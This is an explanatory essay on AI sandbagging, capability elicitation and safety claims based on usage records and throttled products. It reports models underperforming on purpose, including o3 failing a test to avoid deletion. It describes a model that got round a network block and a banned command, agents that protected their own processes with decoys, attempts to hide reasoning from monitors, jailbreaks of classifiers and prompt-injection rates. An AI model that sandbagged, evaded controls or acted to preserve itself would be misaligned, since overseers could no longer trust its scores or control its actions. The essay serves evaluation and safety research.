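Even a well-funded evaluator with the best tools can record a low score because someone made the system underperform on purpose. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 post by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". A system underperforms if it scores well below what it could achieve with the best available elicitation. The underperformance is strategic if whoever causes it, either the AI system itself or its developer, expects to benefit. The post uses "developer" to mean any organisation responsible for the system.

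The post gives a hypothetical example of each. In one, a company knows its model is dangerously persuasive and trains it to do badly on the persuasion benchmark a regulator uses. In the other, a model with goals of its own deliberately makes mistakes on a test of whether it can copy itself off the company's servers, so that the company will release it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses "sandbagging" to mean secretly holding back on any request. Van der Weij and colleagues define it more narrowly, leaving out everyday use, partly because the remedies there would probably be different.

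### Where throttling ends and sandbagging begins

A vendor can throttle a model for any reason, but sandbagging should require an aim to mislead the people assessing it. The post's definition doesn't include this requirement, so read literally it covers Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately made that model worse at hacking and benefited from the low scores, which helped to justify a public release. But Anthropic labelled the configuration it had tested and also published the stronger results for Mythos 5, so the scores did not mislead readers about the model.

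Suppose a vendor lowers the reasoning effort on a cheap plan to sell upgrades. A year later, it submits that plan to a regulator that wants to know whether the model could help design weapons. If the vendor explains what it has submitted, the test is still poor, but the vendor has been honest. If the vendor lets the regulator believe that the plan shows the model's full capability, it is sandbagging, even though it changed no settings for the test.

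A silent limit can also lower a test score by accident. Anthropic's original limit on frontier AI development could have lowered Fable 5's score if an outside tester had asked it to build training infrastructure. That wouldn't have been sandbagging, because Anthropic didn't intend the limit to affect anyone's test, and it ran its own tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5. It would have been sandbagging if Anthropic had learned of the misleading score and kept quiet because a low score suited it.

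The clearest case is Volkswagen, which fitted millions of diesel cars with defeat devices that reduced emissions only during tests. In normal driving, the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The post describes this as a form of sandbagging, and the comparison works if emissions stand for a dangerous capability that the test should reveal.

A throttled plan works the same way for a regulator as for a customer, whereas a defeat device changes a product's behavior during testing. An evaluator could look for the AI equivalent of a defeat device by sending the same tasks through an official test account and an ordinary customer's account. The vendor would need to explain any clear gap between the scores. But this check wouldn't catch a vendor that passes off its cheap plan as its best, because the plan would be equally weak on both accounts.

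A reader's comment on *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* questions whether sandbagging should be defined by intent. The post doesn't count a model as sandbagging if it fails a test because its training data happened to include weaker models' wrong answers. Yet inside the model, this accident might look the same as deliberate training to fail. The commenter's objection is reasonable for engineers, since the same retraining might fix both. But a regulator deciding whether to believe the company's next submission still needs to know whether the failure was deliberate.

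### Models that hold back on their own

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that a high score would lead to deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to protect itself. Because the researchers contrived this situation, the result shows that o3 could sandbag, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

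A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them. O'Brien cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 80 percent of evaluations as tests, up from 72 percent for the previous model. But Opus 4.6 mentioned this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for the earlier model. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed a test.

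They also rarely know what a model's score should have been. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model is willing to sandbag at all. The researchers tell the model that it has answered ten data-analysis questions correctly, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will undergo training to remove its ability to sabotage research. If the model then fails a question it could normally answer, they have reason to distrust its other scores, but no proof that it held back on any of those tests.

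### Recovering a known hidden ability

Researchers test methods for finding hidden capability on models they build with a known hidden capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure a model's full ability with the password, then test how much of it they could recover without it.

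The most effective method was fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

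The quality of the demonstrations mattered a lot. Models trained on a mediocre model's answers outperformed that model but often fell far short of their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem arises whenever a model is better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

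An evaluator who can recognise good answers but can't produce them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. This often worked, but it worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because it then produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

### UK AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who actively try to fool auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues did not. UK AISI held a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which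 tests. For comparison, the blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that it knew to be honest.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

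| Model | What it really did | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Performed honestly | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Performed honestly | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Performed honestly | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get at most one right about 19 percent of the time, so this doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing. The team's estimates were probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50 percent.

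After the first phase, the blue team mistakenly called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its errors looked natural. An automated transcript reader also wrongly flagged Baobab as suspicious because its 49.9 percent on a science test seemed to be aimed at looking neither too weak nor too strong.

Yew was a copy of the team's small, honest comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it appeared larger. The investigators expected a larger model to perform better, so they found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with a throttled product by expecting it to perform like the full model and blaming the model for the difference.

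The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise dishonesty in a model's internal signals. The probes flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger Claude model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed its sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking test, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so much of the gain would have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. Honest models sometimes improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions.

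Taylor and colleagues conclude that recovering hidden capability may be easier than proving that a model was hiding it. They recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of each test task, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is good advice for a risk assessor, who mainly needs to know what the model can do, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust the model or its developer.

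An evaluator also needs demonstrations of the right task. Training Oak on other kinds of problem didn't improve its hacking score, so a test of weapons-related skills might require correct examples of weapons-related work. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either sandbagger, although earlier studies had some success using material closer to the tests. Developers often measure dangerous capabilities on a version of the model without refusals, but that version may still sandbag.

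Real sandbagging could be harder to remove than a password lock, because a model that sandbags strategically might perform well during training and hold back elsewhere. It could also be easier to detect, if the model has to reason in writing about when to fail.

### Newer methods and clues in the mistakes

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models by intervening in a few of their internal circuits. It is not known whether this would work on a model that began sandbagging on its own. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off selected attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, also restores suppressed abilities. Switching off these heads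 does little harm to the model's accuracy when it is answering honestly.

Both methods require access to the inside of the model, which customers don't have. Someone who sees only the answers has to look for clues in the mistakes. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a technique that psychologists use to detect patients who fake an impairment. A person who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get fewer than 15 right less than 1 percent of the time. Anyone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

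Checking for scores below chance would catch clumsy sandbagging. When Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20 percent of its ability, it got only 1.2 percent of a set of four-option questions right. But when the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* were told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers, which can leave the score close to chance.

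Gan and colleagues found a similar habit in a model they had trained to reach lower target scores. At its weakest, 97 percent of its new mistakes fell on a single answer letter, while every ordinary model in their comparison put less than 30 percent on any one letter. Counting letters could therefore expose such a model, unless someone had prepared it for that check. However, people who sorted its reasoning errors by type found the same mix as in a naturally weak model. So unusual mistakes are a good reason to investigate a model, but their absence doesn't rule out sandbagging.

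A model that scores well on general tests may still be sandbagging on tests of dangerous skills. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous skills while keeping their general performance.

A model's own answers about whether it is sandbagging are also weak evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models that had not been trained to sandbag eleven yes-or-no questions about it. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three and Llama 3.1 8B on six.

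### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

Anthropic checked Mythos 5 for sandbagging by having an earlier model, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests on the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, and 740 came from AI research and cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 itself. A researcher then reviewed the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

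In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only version considered refusing but then made a proper effort. In two, the task was to design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' safety screening, and the model's reasoning showed an intention not to try too hard at the evasion. In the last, the model decided against a trick that would have made a program look faster than it was.

These cases don't fit the definition of sandbagging very well. The helpful-only version hesitated because of possible harm, with no sign that it was trying to appear less capable. In some transcripts, it warned that its design wouldn't get past modern screening. Such hesitation could still lower a score. Anthropic thinks the effect was small because the model's doubts didn't noticeably worsen its work and several of the most important tests used harmless tasks that gave it no reason to hesitate.

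Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final Mythos 5. This is only modestly reassuring because transcript reading also failed to catch Cedar. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 followed instructions restricting its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 64 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Opus 4.8. A model with this much control might be able to keep a plan to underperform out of its written reasoning.

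Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 would struggle to hide sandbagging from a monitor that could read its reasoning. Anthropic told the model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting such a monitor. The model mentioned the task in its reasoning in nearly every attempt, despite a warning not to, and the monitor almost always caught it. With a specially optimised prompt, the model succeeded 9.2 percent of the time.

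### How hidden limits can mask a sandbagging model

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, argues that undisclosed limits leave evaluators unable to tell whether a model failed at a task or the vendor blocked it. Such limits also make it harder to notice a model that is sandbagging on its own, because evaluators can attribute its poor results to the vendor's restrictions.

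Suppose that a vendor's silent limits weaken the answers to 4 percent of an evaluator's tasks, and that the model deliberately holds back on a different 1 percent. In 1,000 tasks there are then 40 deliberate shortfalls caused by the vendor and 10 caused by the model. The model's share is

10 / (40 + 10) = 20 percent.

One in five deliberate shortfalls comes from the model, and the rest come from the vendor. An evaluator who attributed all of them to the vendor would be right 80% of the time but would miss every case of sandbagging by the model.

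Knowing only the overall rate wouldn't help much. If the vendor said its limits affected about 4 percent of tasks, an evaluator who found 5 percent in a test of 1,000 could easily blame an unusual mix of questions. With a record of which 40 tasks the limits affected, the evaluator could set them aside and investigate the other ten. The vendor could give evaluators this record privately, even if it kept the limits hidden from ordinary users.

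The choice of test affects how much a developer's limits hide sandbagging by the model itself. Anthropic expected its silent limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If the limit affected a test at that rate and the model held back on 1 percent of tasks, the model would account for about 97 percent of the deliberate shortfalls, so the limit would hide almost nothing. But in a test made up entirely of frontier AI development work, the limit might have affected nearly every task.

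Developers can reply that they can give evaluators a version without the limits. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. UK AISI received a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and its full written reasoning. If a developer also removes any silent limits, an evaluator can run the same tasks on the limited and unlimited versions and attribute the difference to the limits. Any remaining weakness in the unlimited version is then due to inability, poor elicitation or sandbagging.

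Access to an unlimited version of the model helps evaluators who can get it, but not a university researcher who has only bought the public product. It also requires trust in the developer, since a company that wanted to sandbag could hand over a weakened model and call it unlimited. Evaluators can partly check this by comparing the two versions, because an unlimited version should do at least as well as the public product on every kind of task. If it did clearly worse on one of them, they would have reason to doubt the label, but a developer that had weakened both versions could still pass this check.

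Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. UK AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would cheat on impossible tasks but couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because it had too little time and partly because the model might have recognised the tests. O'Brien wants independent evaluators to have more time, as well as access to models' internal signals, developers' own test results and details of how developers have configured their products. The configuration details would help most with throttling, because an evaluator who had only the public product but knew every limit on it could at least leave out the tasks those limits affect.

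## Safety claims that rest on how a product behaves in use

A vendor or an outsider can judge a model's safety by what has happened while people used it, instead of by testing it. A chatbot seems safe if millions of people have used it for months and nobody has done anything terrible with it. But if the vendor has throttled the product, that record may cover only the throttled version.

Evidence from real use has a big advantage over test results because models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them. A model has less reason to suspect a test when an ordinary customer asks it to fix a spreadsheet. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed statements about being tested, the model's rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose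 from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such statements, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

### From a clean record to a claim of safety

The argument from use to safety needs four premises:

1. The product has caused little harm so far.
2. The configuration people have been using is the one that matters for the risk.
3. The limits on it hold against people who want to get past them.
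4. The configuration will not change.

If the vendor has imposed no limits, attackers have nothing to get past and customers have always used the full model. Throttling removes both advantages, so the vendor has to show that nobody important is using a stronger version and that the limits work.

### Unable to do harm, or prevented from doing it

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. If AI becomes much more powerful, the developer might also defer to credible AI advisers. Later work has developed particular kinds of control. *A Concrete Roadmap towards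 Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) bases its argument on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A throttled product's good behaviour is evidence that its safeguards work, but not that the underlying model lacks the ability to cause harm. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5, with its classifiers running, gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. In tests on a stripped-down part of the Firefox browser, the same model without classifiers produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8.

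| Why the product doesn't do the harmful thing | What the vendor can claim | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak | Inability | Better tools, more computation or further training |
| The vendor caps effort or context | Control | Another tier, or the API, without the cap |
| Classifiers divert the request | Control | A jailbreak, stolen weights or a looser setting |
| Only vetted customers have access | Control | A dishonest customer or a stolen account |

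It is hard to prove that a model can't do something, even when the model hasn't been throttled. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that success on a test proves a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly. On one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When the Naptime project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

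People's experience of using a model can still be decent evidence that it can't do something, if they have the full model and want its best work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not automate AI research mainly because its own staff had used the model extensively and found it far from able to replace them, especially the senior researchers. Anthropic's older tests no longer helped, because Mythos 5 beat the thresholds on all but one. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but thought it was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

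Anthropic's researchers had strong reason to draw out Mythos 5's full abilities, so its poor results are some evidence of its limits, unless the model was sandbagging. The public record of Fable 5 offers no comparable evidence about hacking ability, because the product passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

### How much a record without incidents proves

Suppose a vendor has recorded 30,000 sessions and no serious incidents. If each session independently has a probability *p* of causing one, the probability of a clean record is

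(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For small *p* the solution is very close to 3 divided by the number of sessions, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore

3 / 30,000 = 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that only 600 of those sessions ran at full capability and the vendor had throttled the other 29,400. For the full-capability tier, the record supports a bound of only

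3 / 600 = 1 in 200,

which is 50 times weaker. If the vendor removed the limits and customers then ran a million sessions, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 incidents and a rate of 1 in 200 would mean 5,000. The true number could be zero. But someone who applied the first bound to the unlimited product would be claiming far more than the record supports.

A count of full-capability sessions can be misleading too. Fable 5 ran on its own weights in more than 95 percent of sessions, but the classifiers diverted the rest because of their subject, including most of the sessions about hacking or biology. Sessions in which Fable 5 writes contracts, however many there are, provide almost no evidence of what it would do for a hacker.

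The calculation also assumes that the vendor hears about every incident. If it hears about only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes

3 / (number of sessions × *d*).

If only a quarter of incidents are reported, the bound weakens to 1 in 2,500 for all sessions and 1 in 50 for the full-capability ones. Underreporting is likely, because a criminal who gets useful help has no reason to report it. Anthropic also says it can monitor customers' use of its models much less closely than its own use.

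A rate per session also averages over people with very different intentions. Suppose that just ten of the 30,000 sessions came from people seriously trying to cause harm, and that all ten failed. The upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is then

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 percent.

Even a safeguard that failed against one attacker in ten would produce such a record about 35 percent of the time. Collecting ten million more sessions from students and accountants would not lower the 26 percent bound.

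### Use inside the company

The public record leaves out people who use the model without its public limits, including the vendor's own staff. Anthropic's employees used early versions of Mythos 5 extensively before the launch. The company automatically reviewed most internal traffic and found that the model had tried to get around a restriction in less than 0.01 percent of its outputs, usually to finish an assigned task.

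In one case, Mythos 5 disguised the destination of its web traffic to get past a network block, and noted in its reasoning that this might count as evading security controls. In another, it got around a ban on a command by giving the command a different name. When Anthropic accidentally started several agents in one workspace, they shut down one another's processes and launched decoys to protect their own. The company found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception.

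None of this was catastrophic, and a rate below 0.01 percent is low, but a company whose agents produce a million outputs a day could still see up to 100 such attempts daily. Someone who examined only customers' experience of Fable 5 would not know about them.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without the company's permission, but couldn't have made them robust against serious countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months. This risk exists whether or not the company has released the model, so even perfect classifiers on the public product wouldn't reduce it.

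Apollo Research makes a related complaint in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using earlier versions for a long time. A misaligned model could have tried to corrupt its successor's training, and testing the final version might not reveal the attempt.

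### Stolen weights

Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers. The stolen model would still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but a thief with some expertise could train that away.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a safety case assumes outsiders lack something the evaluators have, such as a version of the model without refusals, then it depends critically on preventing theft. The same applies if it assumes outsiders lack the unfiltered model. They think AI companies' security in 2024 was far from good enough to stop determined states.

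Anthropic warns that such a state might gain access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, but it doesn't think states are prioritizing this or that the risk is higher than for other models already on the market. The second point is only mildly reassuring, because a state has several chances if several companies' models are equally easy to steal.

### How well the limits hold up under attack

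Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small detector examines the model's internal signals in all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic and several outside groups attacked these safeguards before the launch.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable long ones |
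| Invited bug bounty participants | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Public bug bounty participants | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | An exploit for a Firefox vulnerability |

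The automated attacker completed 57 percent of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, so Fable 5's limits were a large improvement. But the bug bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants spent nearly all of them attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Unlike a real attacker, participants also couldn't automate their attacks heavily, because they had no API access, and they couldn't go back a step after the classifier stopped them.

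The safeguards can also act late. On one set of exploit-writing tasks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model may already have done useful work by then, and an attacker might be able to avoid being flagged by splitting a job into shorter pieces.

Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and says it will quickly update them if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Classifiers that strong would stop most people, but a well-funded group could keep up an attack for that long. Experts have defeated other vendors' safeguards. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that applied it automatically.

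Anthropic also ran a smaller test of Fable 5's susceptibility to misuse, in which an AI investigator carried out about 440 investigations with the production classifiers switched on. Fable 5 was less susceptible than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, but requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversations. Because Opus 4.8 gave many of the answers, this is a poor test of the underlying model, though a fair test of the product. Anthropic found that without the classifiers, Mythos 5 would sometimes knowingly help with misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons development.

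### A record goes out of date

Even a long, well-monitored record of use applies only to the configuration that produced it. Anthropic updates its classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models. It describes its safety results for Fable 5 as a snapshot from early June 2026. By the end of September, it had tightened the cybersecurity classifier, loosened the biology ones and released Fable 5.1 with more freedom to look for software vulnerabilities.

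Suppose the 30,000 sessions took place over 60 days and the vendor loosened a classifier six days ago. If use was steady, only about 3,000 sessions took place under the current settings, so the bound for today's product is 1 in 1,000. The older sessions are still some evidence, because most of the system is the same. But they are the weakest evidence in the area where the vendor changed the limits, which is also where people most want to know whether the product is safe.

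A vendor can reduce this problem by loosening limits gradually. If it first lifts a restriction for 1 percent of users, it can observe sessions without that restriction before everyone has access. This works for accidents and common kinds of misuse, but not for rare, severe misuse, because a trial of a few thousand people will probably contain no serious attackers.

### What throttling achieves

Throttling can still hinder attackers considerably, as the Firefox results for the fallback model show. With a success rate of 88.4 percent, Mythos 5 needs about 1.1 attempts for each working exploit. Opus 4.8, at 8.8 percent, needs about 11 if its chance is the same each time. In practice, Opus 4.8 probably fails on some vulnerabilities however often it tries, so the difference is likely to be larger. Many attackers would give up, though a patient one with a big budget might keep trying.

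Throttling also lets a company release a model in stages. Members of Project Glasswing had about two months to fix vulnerabilities before the public got Fable 5, and those fixes still protect people after attackers get similar tools. The head start is less useful if a competitor soon sells an equally capable model with weaker limits.

Staged release also produces better evidence. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, so their sessions belong with the 600 in the example rather than the 29,400. These sessions can show whether the full model makes dangerous mistakes or ignores instructions, but they provide little evidence about deliberate misuse because Anthropic chose the partners for being trustworthy.

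Anthropic worries that a misaligned Claude could sabotage research at other companies that build advanced AI. The limit on frontier AI development also helps reduce this risk, because it makes Fable 5 less useful for such research and gives those companies less reason to rely on it.

### Are weaker tiers less safe?

A cheap tier may be less dangerous when a criminal uses it and still be more dangerous for its own users. One danger to users is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that an AI agent reads. If the agent follows them, it might send the user's private messages to the attacker. The table shows how often such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 tests, without and with the company's extra safeguards. All three models reasoned before answering.

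| What the agent was doing | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 12.71%, then 2.99% |
| Operating a computer | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 12.0%, then 6.21% |
| Browsing the web | 29.7%, then 6.5% | 31.5%, then 0.5% | 50.7%, then 24.7% |

Sonnet, the cheapest of the three, did worst in every row. The comparison in the first row is slightly unfair because the attacker had practised on Sonnet 4.6. The rates come from skilled attackers who made many attempts, so ordinary users face much lower rates.

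Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. With its extra safeguards, Opus 4.8 was safer for browsing than the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic then built better safeguards, which cut successful browsing attacks to zero for Mythos 5, 0.08 percent for Opus 4.8 and 1.16 percent for Sonnet 4.6. A vendor that gives its cheap tier the best safeguards can remove most of the difference in safety between tiers.

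Turning off a model's reasoning is closer to throttling than selling a smaller model is, and its effect on safety is inconsistent. Without reasoning, Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable when writing code (17.44 percent, compared with 7.03 percent with reasoning) but less vulnerable when browsing (17.8 percent, compared with 31.5 percent). A low-effort tier could therefore be safer or less safe, so it should be tested.

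Smaller models also tend to make more factual mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o4-mini invented answers to 48 percent of the questions in a test of facts about people, compared with 33 percent for the larger o3. But the older o1 did so only 16 percent of the time, so size wasn't the whole explanation. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, Sonnet 4.6 took drastic, unrequested actions more often than Mythos 5 and behaved much less consistently.

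The gap between models in handling harmful requests can depend on how they are used. When Anthropic asked single harmful questions through the API, Sonnet 4.6 gave a harmless response 97.7 percent of the time and Mythos 5 97.1 percent. As coding agents, Sonnet 4.6 refused 77 percent of malicious requests, Mythos 5 90 percent and Opus 4.8 95 percent.

Fallback can expose users of one tier to the weaknesses of another. Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests on Mythos 5 alone so that the classifiers wouldn't confuse the results, and it calls Fable 5 its most robust public model because the two share the same core. But a Fable 5 user whose coding task touches on security may be switched to Opus 4.8, which attacks succeeded against about 15 times as often in coding tests run without safeguards. In principle, an attacker could put hacking terms in a file to trigger the switch and then target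 the weaker model. Anthropic's published tests don't cover this combination.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who only have a subscription can't check most of the argument's premises. They would need to know how many sessions ran in each configuration, how the company detects incidents and what its staff use internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outsiders work inside their companies.

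Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

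In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was allowed to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was also allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

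Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. That is better than trusting only the company, because METR has seen the evidence and has its own reputation to protect. But other experts can't check its reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and OpenAI has agreed to let it explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment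 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the access of employees. The objection is fair, since a six-week review of one set of tests offers much less access than an employee has. Still, even these limited projects could reveal something about internal use, which customers can't study. Neither Apollo's project nor Transluce's focuses on the limits that separate product tiers.

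Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, which may be difficult when AI companies are among the main sources of funding.

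Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. This would suit throttled products. For example, a vendor might claim that no customer outside its vetting programme used the unfiltered model in the past three months, and an evaluator with access to the records could check. The evaluator could also count how many sessions ran at full capability, which would show whether the vendor should quote 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 200.

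### What the law requires vendors to report

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so customers and researchers don't see them.

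In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice give regulators a report on each of their most capable models. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This can happen because further training, new tools or more computation has made the model more capable, or because people are using it in a substantially different way. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the new version.

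The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California's law is stronger on this point because it expressly covers internal use.

The EU's code is probably stronger than California's rules on changes to a public product's limits. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifiers in August, it didn't need to alter the model's weights, so the result might not count as a modified model in California. The EU's code could require an updated report if the looser classifiers undermined Anthropic's earlier case for accepting the risk. But Abraham and Bucknall's complaint applies here too, because the rules don't clearly specify how large a change must be to require an update.
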